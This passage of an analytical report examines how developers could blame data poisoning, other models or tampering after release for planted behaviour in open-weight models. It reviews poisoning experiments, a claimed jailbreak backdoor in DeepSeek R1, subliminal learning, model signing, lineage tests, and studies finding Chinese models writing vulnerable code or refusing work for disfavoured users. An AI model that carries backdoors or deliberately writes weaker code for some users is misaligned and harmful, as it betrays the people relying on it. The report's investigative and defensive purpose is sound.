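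Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, so the rate for a single try is lower. The strong results also took about half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the data. The success rate fell to 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, an amount they tested only with the rare characters and in a single training run.

Graf and colleagues tested a milder payload, a preference for one brand over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Pretraining on poisoned comments shifted the preferences of every model they tried, but ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in the fine-tuning examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Preference training on clean data, in which the model learns to favor the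 better of two answers, disabled the backdoor.

| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | Payload | Amount of poison | Effect after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | Gibberish | 250 documents | Not tested |
| Hu and colleagues, company name | 4 billion | Running an attacker's script | 0.1% of tokens | 92.7% success in 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues, rare characters | 4 billion | Running an attacker's script | 0.1% of tokens | 10.5% success in 32 tries |
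| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Preferring one brand | 0.1% of tokens | Shift fell from 19 points to 2.6 |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | 8 billion | Complying with harmful requests | 2% of refusal examples | Switched off |

These results conflict on the effect of model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate with the company name rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning. Nobody has tested either trend on a model as large as those that companies release.

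They also seem to disagree about preference training. Hu and colleagues used the same public preference dataset that switched off the refusal backdoor, but it left their own backdoor almost unchanged. This is probably because the dataset teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which counteracts a backdoor that makes a model comply but is unrelated to a download command that appears beside a company's name. Later training should remove a planted behavior only when it addresses that behavior. Similarly, good examples failed to remove accidental misbehavior when none of them contained the cue.

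This makes the poisoning excuse more credible for a narrow behavior than for a broad one. A developer's ordinary training is unlikely to include the name of one defense contractor, so it might well leave a behavior tied to that name intact. But the payload in all of these experiments was either a general tendency or a fixed piece of text. A saboteur would most want subtle flaws fitted to whatever code the model is editing, and Hu and colleagues say they have not shown that an outsider can plant those as durably.

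It is also uncertain how much poisoned data an outsider would need. Alibaba drew Qwen3-Next's training data from a collection of 36 trillion tokens. A tenth of a percent of that collection would be 36 billion tokens, far more than an outsider could easily place. If the number of documents matters more than their share, as it did for gibberish, half a million documents might be enough. Placing that many would take a large campaign, though not an impossible one for a government.

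### Did Pliny poison DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne write that such attacks are "already happening in the wild" and give the example of a person who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. Pliny is known for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and keeps a public collection of them on GitHub. Banerjee and Aarne say he backdoored DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025 by placing malicious text in code repositories that the model later trained on. Their only source is a blog post by Pliny and Marco Figueroa of 0DIN, a program that rewards people for finding flaws in AI models.

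In that post, *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that R1 dropped its safety rules when prompted to research what Pliny had written about liberating AI models and then liberate itself. They say the prompt worked without a live internet connection. They conclude that R1 must have learned from Pliny's repository, and they treat the prompt's success as confirmation.

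The prompt's success cannot confirm that. If R1 could search the web when it received the prompt, it could have found the jailbreaks and followed them on the spot. That would be a different attack, indirect prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions in something it has just looked up. This attack requires nothing special in the weights, and switching off the search tool stops it. Figueroa and Pliny say there was no search, but they describe no test that would let a reader check.

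Even without a search, the prompt might have worked for other reasons. R1 might have complied with any prompt of this kind, whatever name it contained. It might also have learned Pliny's reputation from news reports and social media and responded in keeping with it. An investigator could distinguish between these possibilities by downloading R1, running it offline, and comparing its responses to the original prompt and to one that names an invented hacker. Figueroa and Pliny do not mention any such comparison or any examination of DeepSeek's training data.

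A similar incident makes a search more likely. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Pliny had jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with an 11-word prompt. Pliny said the prompt used Qwen's search tool to fetch text he had put on the internet months before, though some observers called that data poisoning too. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classified the attack as indirect prompt injection, but said it could become data poisoning if a model trained on the same repositories.

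R1's training data may well have included Pliny's collection, since developers gather public code in bulk. The blog post does not show that it did, or that this caused the result. A developer that cites the case as proof that outsiders have poisoned a major model is relying on a claim that nobody seems to have tested.

### Propaganda in the training data

There is better evidence that outsiders are trying to influence models. DFRLab studied the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of articles. It considers it almost certain that the network is meant to shape AI models' answers. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

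DFRLab could not show that any model had learned from these articles. It tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, but the network published most of the articles after the model's training data ended in December 2023. DFRLab got the model to reproduce, nearly word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of the almost 10,000 pages that Common Crawl had archived from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation. A developer that finds hostile pages in a web archive still has to show that its model trained on them.

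Text can also bias a model even if the writer was not thinking about AI. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for passages that match news articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in the dataset.

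To measure the effect, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial models had a similar tilt. In 75.3% of cases in a blind comparison described on the researchers' project website, human raters judged the answer to a question about China more favorable when the model had answered in Chinese. Waight and colleagues compare this influence to data poisoning, but say that the influence does not require intent.

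The study covers American models, including ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers had no wish to flatter Beijing. A Chinese model could therefore praise the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English without anyone having planted that behavior deliberately. But the Chinese state is not a complete outsider to a Chinese developer, because it regulates the company as well as scripting the news. A broad tilt in political answers also lends little support to a developer who blames outside data when its model harms one customer in one specific way.

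### Traits inherited from another model

A developer could also blame another AI model. Many companies train on text that a stronger or more specialized model has written, which is cheaper than paying people to write it. In ordinary imitation, the new model picks up whatever the text contains, so if the older model writes flawed code, the new one learns to do the same.

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, developed the same preference after they trained it on those numbers, although the numbers never referred to owls. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after they filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

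The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model, or very nearly the same one. When they do, training the student to copy the teacher's output moves its weights toward the teacher's, which makes it more like the teacher even on unrelated subjects. Training a student that started from different weights need not have this effect, and Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally did not pass on in such cases.

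This condition rules out many versions of the excuse. A developer that trained its own model from scratch and then fine-tuned it on answers from a rival's chatbot cannot plausibly blame subliminal learning, because the two models do not share a starting point. The new model could still have learned a fault that was visible in those answers. But if the rival's model misbehaved only when a prompt named a certain customer, the new model should learn that behavior only from copied conversations that named the customer.

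The excuse is more plausible for a company that builds on somebody else's open-weight model, as Rakuten built on DeepSeek V3. If the company then trains its model on text from another model with the same base, its model could inherit a trait that nobody could find by reading the text. Subliminal learning could also happen when developers use one version of a model to write training data for the next, but the source would then be the developer's own model. This would explain how the behavior spread but not who started it.

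Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) raises the possibility that an attacker with access to a half-trained model could refine this effect to create innocent-looking training data. For a closed model, only an insider or a thief would have that access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer can more easily argue that an outsider had the necessary access. The attack is still speculative, and Forethought lists it as a question for research.

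### Testing the excuse

The first step in testing this excuse is to ask who gains from the payload. A command that fetches a script has to contain an address, and somebody registered that address. If it belongs to a criminal group, the excuse becomes much more believable. If the payload sends data to the developer's own servers, few outsiders would benefit, except perhaps a rival who wanted to frame the developer. A file sent to cloud storage is harder to interpret, because anyone can rent space from a provider such as Alibaba Cloud and the file's significance depends on who rented it.

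Motive will often fail to show whether the developer or its government planted a payload, because one that serves the state's interests could come from either. Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario in which Chinese intelligence officers fill public code repositories with poisoned data so that an American coding model will write exploitable code for American organizations. An intelligence service could poison a Chinese model in the same way without telling its developer. It might also ask the developer to plant the payload, which would be easier and more reliable.

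The developer's strongest evidence would be the poisoned documents and records showing that the model trained on them. Methods that trace behavior to training examples could then link the planted behavior to those documents. If the developer blames poisoning but refuses to let outsiders examine the data, there is little reason to believe the claim.

Finding the poisoned documents would still not clear the developer, which could have written them itself and posted them anonymously as web comments or code repositories. The developer would have an advantage over a real outsider because it knows its own filters and could write text that passes them. Putting the examples directly into its private training data would be simpler, but would leave it without a public source to blame.

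For a dishonest developer, the drawback of planting poisoned data on the open web is that other companies collect the same pages. Their models might acquire the same behavior, and their researchers might find the source. If several unrelated models misbehave in the same way, an outside poisoner is a good explanation. Misbehavior in only one model makes its developer only slightly more suspect, because the developer's filters may have let through documents that other companies' filters removed.

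The culprit could also be an employee, a contractor, or a hacker who broke into the developer's systems. Forethought counts insiders among the likely attackers and wants companies to keep tamper-proof records of everything that goes into a model. These records would show whether a suspicious document came from a routine web crawl or was added by hand. They would also make it riskier for a dishonest developer to blame someone else, since it could not alter the records after the behavior was discovered.

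### Intent and negligence

A developer that did not plant the behavior may still have been careless in letting it in. How careless it was depends on which precautions were available when it assembled the data. CheckFirst, a research organization, maintains a public dashboard of the Pravda network's output, so a developer that trained on those pages could easily have excluded them. DFRLab thinks smaller developers and those that release open weights are less likely to filter rigorously.

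Poisoned comments are harder to keep out. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the rest of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and flag text added to a page between crawls. They published these suggestions in July 2026, when filters generally judged each document as a whole. A developer that trained its model earlier can reasonably say it followed normal practice, but that defense will weaken as the precautions become common.

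Some poison would get past a careful developer. Hu and colleagues' most effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose, so a filter would have little to recognize, yet it would have to catch nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues therefore have more confidence in restricting what an agent may do once it is running. With an open-weight model, the customer often runs the agent and would have to impose those restrictions.

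The more the developer knew or suspected about the poisoned data, the closer its carelessness comes to intent. It may have suspected a source and decided not to look. Someone may have kept documents that the filters had flagged because removing them would have delayed the release. Or someone may have understood what the documents would do and kept them for that reason, which amounts to planting the behavior with another person's material. An investigator would need witnesses or internal records, such as filter logs, to tell these cases apart, as with data chosen for its side effects.

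A developer that proves others poisoned its data clears itself of planting the behavior, but it also tells its customers that an unknown attacker may know how to switch on a hidden behavior in their software. DFRLab goes too far in saying that the only remedy for harmful content in a model's weights is to retrain the model from the beginning, since clean preference training switched off one backdoor. But a developer that does not know the trigger cannot easily check whether further training has worked. A customer who accepts that the developer is innocent could therefore still have good reason to stop using the model.

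## The explanation from changes made after release

If a developer blames a change made after release, its customers have a better reason to stay, because the model it released would be sound and they would only need a clean copy. This explanation is also the easiest of the three to test, because outsiders can run the official checkpoint and look for the behavior.

### How models change hands

Developers usually publish open-weight models on hubs such as Hugging Face, where other people can upload their own versions. Some fine-tune the model and publish the new weights. Others publish an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with the original model. A merge combines the weights of two or more models. Quantization, the usual form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits. A mirror is an unmodified copy at another address.

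People can also change how a model behaves without touching its weights. A chat model comes with a chat template that formats the user's messages for the model, and anyone who edits the template changes the model's input. A hosting service, which runs the model on its own computers for customers, can add instructions, filters or a search tool that customers never see.

Alibaba's Qwen family shows how many versions of a model can be in circulation. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen in August 2026, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Alibaba gave its figure in an emailed statement (Fortune, 2026). The lower count is safer to use because it covers repositories that anyone can look up. Hugging Face also publishes a breakdown of a slightly smaller total, 134,553, which includes about 94,000 adapters,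 29,000 fine-tunes and 10,000 quantized copies.

According to the August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Unsloth, the account whose compressed copies Willison used, was the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Many people therefore build on a model that somebody else has already repackaged.

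With so many versions, it is plausible that someone has altered one maliciously. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, by Verma and Patel, cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. The finding shows that people upload harmful packages, though malicious code is different from hidden behavior in the weights.

### Testing the official checkpoint

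To test the excuse, an investigator downloads the official checkpoint and compares its hashes with those of the suspect copy. The comparison should cover everything the suspect system loads, including adapters, the chat template and configuration files, since an adapter can cause the behavior even when the main weights match the official ones exactly. A mismatch proves little by itself, because converting a file to another format changes its hash even if the model behaves as before.

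The investigator then runs the official checkpoint on a machine they control, using the prompts that produced the behavior. They should record the template, standing instructions, tools, software version and randomness settings, since a difference in any of these could explain a different result.

| Suspect copy | Official checkpoint, run locally | Where the behavior probably entered |
|---|---|---|
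| Same weights | Behavior appears | Before release |
| Different weights | Behavior appears | Before release, and the modifier passed it on |
| Different weights | Behavior does not appear | After release, unless the change exposed something already in the official weights |
| Same weights | Behavior does not appear | In something around the weights, such as an adapter, a template or added instructions |
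| Weights hidden by a hosting service | Behavior does not appear | Probably at the host, if the settings match |

Behavior that was in the model before release could still be an accident or the result of poisoned data. If it appeared afterwards, whoever modified the model may not have intended it either, since fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment.

A negative result is hard to trust when the behavior is rare. If a behavior appeared once in 100,000 actions, the upper limit of Cohere's estimate for Qwen's upload attempts, an investigator would need about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Someone who tried the official checkpoint a thousand times without seeing the behavior would have learned almost nothing about whether a person who modified the model was responsible.

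### What hashes and signatures prove

Comparing hashes is useful only if the investigator knows which file is official. A digital signature helps by tying a list of hashes to whoever holds a secret key. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends that developers sign one list of hashes covering all of a model's files. A valid signature then shows that the key holder signed these files and that nobody has changed them since.

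A signature does not show what the files do, so a developer can sign a model with a planted behavior as easily as a clean one. The developer can also sign a statement about how it trained the model, but customers would still have to trust that the statement is true. In CoSAI's scheme, customers who discover a false statement can only stop trusting the signer.

A valid signature also does not show that the right person used the key, since a thief could sign with it. An employee could alter the model between the end of training and publication, so CoSAI recommends signing at both points. If the two signatures covered different hashes, an investigator would know that the model changed while the developer still had it.

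Signing a model's files protects the developer from blame for other people's changes. If the signed files contain the behavior, the signature is evidence against the developer, because it rules out the excuse that somebody altered them later. CoSAI therefore goes too far when it says that signing makes developers immune to claims of negligence or liability if a model fails.

Adoption of model signing is patchy. NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all of its own models in NGC, its model catalog, since March 2025. It uses a common standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and CoSAI calls NGC the first major hub to offer such signatures at scale. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's hub, Kaggle, on an experiment to make signing easier for people who upload models. But when OpenSSF launched its signing software, it warned that nothing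 on Kaggle or Hugging Face indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developer intended in training. Verma and Patel say that developers of open models rarely sign them and that few users are required to check hashes.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

The checkpoint comparison requires the investigator to know which official model a suspect copy came from. Sellers do not always disclose this, as Rakuten's use of DeepSeek V3 showed. Investigators can use lineage tests to look for evidence in the models themselves that one was derived from the other.

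An investigator with access to the weights can tell which of two related models came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Witness Overlap* by adding a third model from the same family, called a witness. Each model's weights can be treated as a point in a space with billions of dimensions. When two people fine-tune the same parent separately, their models usually move away from it in nearly unrelated directions, at close to a right angle to each other. Measured from one of the children, the directions to the parent and the other child are more similar. If both children moved equally far at a right angle, the angle measured from either child would be 45 degrees.

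The test measures this with the cosine of the angle, which is 0 at a right angle and about 0.71 at 45 degrees. Li and colleagues found an average of 0.023 from parents and 0.553 from children. They chose the model with the lower value as the parent, which gave the right direction for 95.3% of parent-child pairs in a collection of 176 language models. With every available witness, accuracy rose to 99.4%. They took the true family relations from what uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, and did not test the method on weights altered to defeat it.

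Other tests need only the model's answers. *Stemma*, by Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), uses multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong in unusual ways, because a derivative tends to repeat its parent's mistakes. With a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, the test detected 87.8% of related pairs. At that rate, an investigator who compared a suspect model with 200 unrelated models should expect about two false matches. The paper warns against using the score alone to attribute a model.

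Such error rates can depend heavily on test conditions. An older method by Ivica Nikolić and colleagues measures how often two models choose the same next word. In Li and colleagues' collection, it found 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. On the *Stemma* benchmark, where many models received their questions through chat templates, it detected only 19.4% of the related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. It did much better when all the models received plain text.

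*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) propose methods with mathematical limits on false matches, which would be more useful in a dispute. But even a perfect lineage test would only identify the parent model, and the investigator would still have to run the parent to find out whether it had the behavior.

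### Behavior seen only through a hosted service

A hosting service's customers never receive the weights, so they cannot compute their hashes. The service might be running a compressed copy, an older version or a different model. Instructions the service adds might also cause the behavior.

The investigator should start by running the official checkpoint locally with the same prompts. If the behavior appears there, the host did not introduce it. If it does not, the investigator can try other hosts. Behavior that appears at only one of them probably comes from that host. Behavior that appears at several unrelated hosts but not locally suggests that the local test missed a relevant setting. For the same reason, it matters how CrowdStrike and Booz Allen accessed the Chinese models they tested.

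Lineage tests can help identify what a host is running, but they cannot show that the weights are official. *Stemma* detected 93.5% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate across 91 combinations of models and settings, including different instructions, search tools and degrees of randomness. It is designed to recognize a model despite fine-tuning and compression, so it would probably also recognize a tampered copy as a member of the family.

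This excuse doesn't help a developer that runs the hosting service itself, since any later change would be its own. Such a developer could also serve an altered model to hosted customers while publishing clean weights. A local test of those weights would then wrongly seem to clear the developer.

### Behavior that appears only after compression

Many customers run a compressed copy made by a stranger. If the behavior appears in that copy but not in the official checkpoint, the person who compressed it is the obvious suspect. Rebuilding the compressed file from the official weights would show whether that person followed the normal procedure.

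In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) were able to examine 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. None recorded everything an outsider would need to rebuild the file exactly. A complete record was unlikely because the format has no place for the computer and software settings used. Those settings matter because different ones can produce different files from the same weights.

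They then tried to rebuild eight files from four better-documented repositories. They succeeded with one using only the information on the models' pages, and with seven after supplying two missing settings. A failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Looking for a suspiciously large difference is also unreliable, since the statistical test that Liu and Tsai tried did not detect a targeted change to the weights.

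A successful rebuild clears the person who compressed the model but not the developer. Someone could prepare the official weights so that the behavior appears only after an honest user compresses them. Rebuilding the file would then reproduce the behavior every time, and Liu and Tsai say their method cannot detect such attacks. The developer could truthfully say that its release does not show the behavior when run as published.

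Compression can also damage a model by accident, because it rounds the weights. Such damage should make the model somewhat worse at many things, so it is a poor explanation for an exact payload that appears only for one customer. If an investigator compresses the official checkpoint with ordinary tools and finds such a payload, suspicion should fall on whoever had access to the weights before release.

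### When someone replaces the official file

An account holder can upload new files to a repository under the same model name, so the official checkpoint may differ from the one customers downloaded a month earlier. Dated hashes and old copies kept by customers can show that the file changed. The developer, a rogue employee or an intruder who gained control of the account could have made the change. An intruder is a realistic possibility, since Verma and Patel note that in 2023 the security company Wiz found exposed access tokens and weak isolation on Hugging Face.

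If a developer signs all its releases, a replacement without a valid signature supports its claim that someone broke in. A dishonest developer could leave the signature off on purpose, though. If the replacement has a valid signature, the suspects are the people who could use the signing key, including anyone who stole it. Login records and the history of the key's use would then matter more than the model's behavior.

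### How well the excuse holds up

A developer usually can't credibly blame changes made after an official release once an outsider reproduces the behavior from files that match the developer's published hashes. The excuse can remain plausible if someone replaced the file, nobody kept the original hashes, or the behavior is too rare to reproduce. In each case, the developer could help by producing records, so refusing would count against the developer.

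The excuse is much stronger for derivatives. A developer has no control over most of the 151,448 models that other people have built on Qwen, and investigators should not blame it for a derivative's behavior without testing the official checkpoint. A dishonest developer could exploit this by publishing an altered derivative under another name. But that derivative would reach only the people who chose it over thousands of others, whereas a behavior in the official weights could reach all their users and pass into many of the models built on them.

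## Two studies of Chinese models that wrote weaker code

Two American firms have reported that Chinese models write less secure code for some users than for others. CrowdStrike published its study of one DeepSeek model in November 2025, and Booz Allen Hamilton compared four Chinese models with an American one in May 2026. These are the closest public cases to planted behavior with a harmful payload. Both firms measured what the models wrote, but neither inspected the training data, so they could only infer the cause.

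### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike, which sells security software, tested DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. According to *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the researchers used the raw published weights so that filters in DeepSeek's app or hosted service could not affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as cryptography and database access. Every system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and nearly all also described whom the code was for, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They used 121 versions of the system prompt and repeated each request five times, so each model received 30,250 prompts. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code's security.

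Another language model judged each answer on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human analyst scored 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale, and measured against those scores, the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Its F1 score, which falls when a judge misses flawed programs or raises false alarms, was 0.89 out of 1.

When the system prompt described no user, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, close to the 16% that *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports for a Western open model in the same test. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike calls "almost 50%".

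Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* describes a request for a program to handle PayPal payment notifications, which R1 normally wrote securely. When the request said the program was for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, which was not valid PHP, the programming language requested. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a community website for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. R1 built a working site but left out any check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Every repetition of this request produced severe flaws. A football fan club's site had milder flaws, though CrowdStrike gives no count for it.

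R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. R1 sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, then answered with a one-line apology. The researchers used the model without an outside filter, so they concluded that the refusals came from the weights. Refusals are easier to recognize than security flaws, so the refusal finding depends less on the judge.

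### How much the Tibet figure shows

CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet made the code significantly less secure. But it published no significance tests or confidence intervals, and no overall rate for any of these groups. Readers can roughly check the Tibet figure. Fifty tasks repeated five times make 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs and 19% is about 48. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time.

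That would be fair evidence if CrowdStrike had picked this prompt in advance, but it had about 120 descriptions to choose from, and chance alone would make roughly two of them look at least this much worse than the baseline. Uren suspected the company had picked its worst results, because it gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet in other settings.

Tibet may also account for only part of the rise. The Washington Post had reported some of CrowdStrike's results in September 2025, and midian182's TechSpot article *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* repeats a figure of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general. If that figure came from the same runs, the words "industrial control system" caused nearly half of the rise, and adding Tibet increased the number of vulnerable programs from 57 to 68.

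The September results included a larger effect for the militant group Islamic State. R1's code for the group was flawed 42.1% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. A model might write worse code for terrorists because of negative associations it learned in training, even without any Chinese political training. CrowdStrike gave Western models the same prompts but published only their baseline rates of vulnerable code, so it is unclear whether they do the same.

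The judge may also have made errors. If they were equally common with and without a trigger, they would obscure a real difference rather than create a false one. But a language model's verdict on code can depend on how the code is presented. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), Meta's LLaMA 4 flagged 91% of vulnerable C and C++ programs under neutral wording and 54% under positive framing. CrowdStrike does not say whether its judge saw the system prompts or whether it was equally accurate for every group. Even a judge that saw only the code could have noticed the word "Uyghurs" in it.

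The broader claim may still be right. CrowdStrike tried the political groups in several settings, so it could have pooled far more than 250 answers for each. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how large or consistent the effect was.

### A failed replication

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes four attempts by the researcher gersonkroiz and a colleague to reproduce the result, which they could not do. The first followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its main triggers and a control, using 20 tasks and five answers to each. The second replaced the five-point scale with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. The third tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general. The fourth used 282 tasks from a security benchmark that CrowdStrike had helped create, with an ordinary code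 analyzer instead of a language model judging the answers.

None of the four attempts showed a noticeable difference. In some of the programming tests, R1 refused only after the researchers described the customer as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

But the attempts were too small to rule out the effect that CrowdStrike reported. A study needs about 400 answers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%, and the first attempt had 100. The judge also marked 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable when there was no trigger. A reader who checked the answers agreed that they were insecure, so a trigger could not have raised the rate much on these tasks. gersonkroiz adds that the team had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out details that might matter. The failed attempts are evidence against a large effect that appears on any programming task,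 but only weak evidence against a modest one.

### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested newer models, mainly to see whether Chinese models write worse code for the US government. CrowdStrike had mostly looked at groups and places that are sensitive in China.

The firm set eight tasks. Four were to write new software, three were to change existing software, and one was to find ten flaws the researchers had planted in a program. They varied the user with 27 short triggers and five longer personas, wrote prompts in English and Chinese, and repeated some tests up to 15 times. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* counts 3,389 runs, of which the firm scored 1,016 for vulnerabilities. The main report mentions "more than 2,800 trials" without explaining the different total. Both documents give findings only for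 the English prompts.

The first column of figures below shows how each model's vulnerability score changed when the user appeared to work for the US government. The second shows how often the model refused mock government tasks on subjects sensitive to Beijing, such as an FBI app for Chinese whistleblowers.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Refusals on sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
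| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Most of the evidence for a serious problem comes from Qwen3-Coder. A 5% change could easily be noise, and Kimi did not change at all. Help Net Security notes that Kimi also had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, lower than Claude's. Chinese origin alone therefore did not make a model's code worse.

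The refusal tests sensibly matched each task about China with one about Russia, so a general reluctance to do military work wouldn't explain why a model refused only the Chinese version. But Booz Allen overstates the result when it writes that every Chinese developer's model refused the Chinese version "in all cases", since its own chart shows DeepSeek refusing 8% of the time.

### What Booz Allen left out

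Booz Allen published no confidence intervals or significance tests. In a webinar transcribed in its *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, a Booz Allen researcher said the test software adds runs when results suggest an effect, to make sure the finding is statistically significant. Adding runs until a difference becomes significant is well known to produce false positives, unless the analyst corrects for it or relies only on the new runs. Booz Allen does not say whether it did either.

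Booz Allen also doesn't report how many programs each result is based on. If it had spread its 1,016 scored runs evenly over five models and 27 triggers, each combination would have had seven or eight runs. The main comparison probably had more. In the appendix, Booz Allen attributes the unscored runs, 70% of the total, to refusals. But the five models' refusal rates average 35% even on the tasks designed to provoke refusals, so refusals probably explain only some of the unscored runs.

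Booz Allen describes the headline comparison differently in its main report and its appendix. In the main report, the chart shows the change for a "U.S. Government Persona". In the appendix, the same chart compares the baseline with a trigger, the phrase "for a United States federal agency". But according to the appendix, the researchers replaced such phrases with longer personas in the code-writing tasks. One persona is an engineer at an American defense contractor who must write hardened code to federal security standards, while the neutral persona has no security instructions. Comparing those two would mix the effect of the employer with the effect of the instructions. The sample prompt, which asks for an administration console for a US government agency, suggests that the headline came from the short phrase. Booz Allen doesn't say whether the chart covers that task alone.

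The appendix also doesn't explain how the firm calculated its score. It mentions Kimi's "vulnerability density", which would normally mean flaws per line of code. In the Booz Allen webinar, a researcher said that Claude wrote much more code when the customer was a federal agency. If the score was a density, a longer program with the same number of flaws would look like an improvement.

The 27 triggers included a Chinese central government agency, a local restaurant and a football club, but Booz Allen published no vulnerability figures for them. Those figures would have allowed a more informative comparison. If Qwen3-Coder's code became just as weak for the Chinese agency, hostility to the United States could not be the reason.

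The accounts also differ on how Booz Allen reached the models. The Booz Allen report lists both cloud services and locally hosted copies among the conditions it varied. In Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*, a company representative said the team had used the Chinese models online and had not run them locally. Hidden instructions from an online host could have affected the results. In one case, MiniMax's reasoning included the phrase "According to my instructions", followed by a ban on military work. Booz Allen treats this as a rule from the model's training, but the host could have inserted it. CrowdStrike's study does not have this problem because its researchers tested the raw weights.

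### Judgments about intent

CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to explain the weaker code. It thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained its models specifically to write insecure code, and suggested emergent misalignment instead. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". DeepSeek might have trained R1 to comply with the law, and R1 might then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, including bad code.

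This explanation is plausible, and the trigger would be related to the training, as one would expect of an accident. But in the original experiment, training on flawed code led to broader misbehavior, whereas here political training would have to lead to flawed code. CrowdStrike did not train a model on political material to see whether that happens.

A stronger reason to doubt sabotage is that the behavior would be ineffective sabotage. A Falun Gong group whose requests are refused nearly half the time will probably choose another model, and invalid code is unlikely to reach a working system. A developer could still have added sabotage to a model that also refuses, since Chinese rules encourage refusals anyway.

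Booz Allen said it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally. In its webinar, the head of its cybersecurity business said the firm was not asserting "a nefarious reason", and a colleague discussing possible ways of steering a model called the matter "undetermined at this point". But some of the firm's other wording implies intent. In the appendix, it refers to "sandbagged code", meaning code that a model deliberately writes worse than it could, and in the main report it says that ordinary tools cannot catch "this level of tradecraft".

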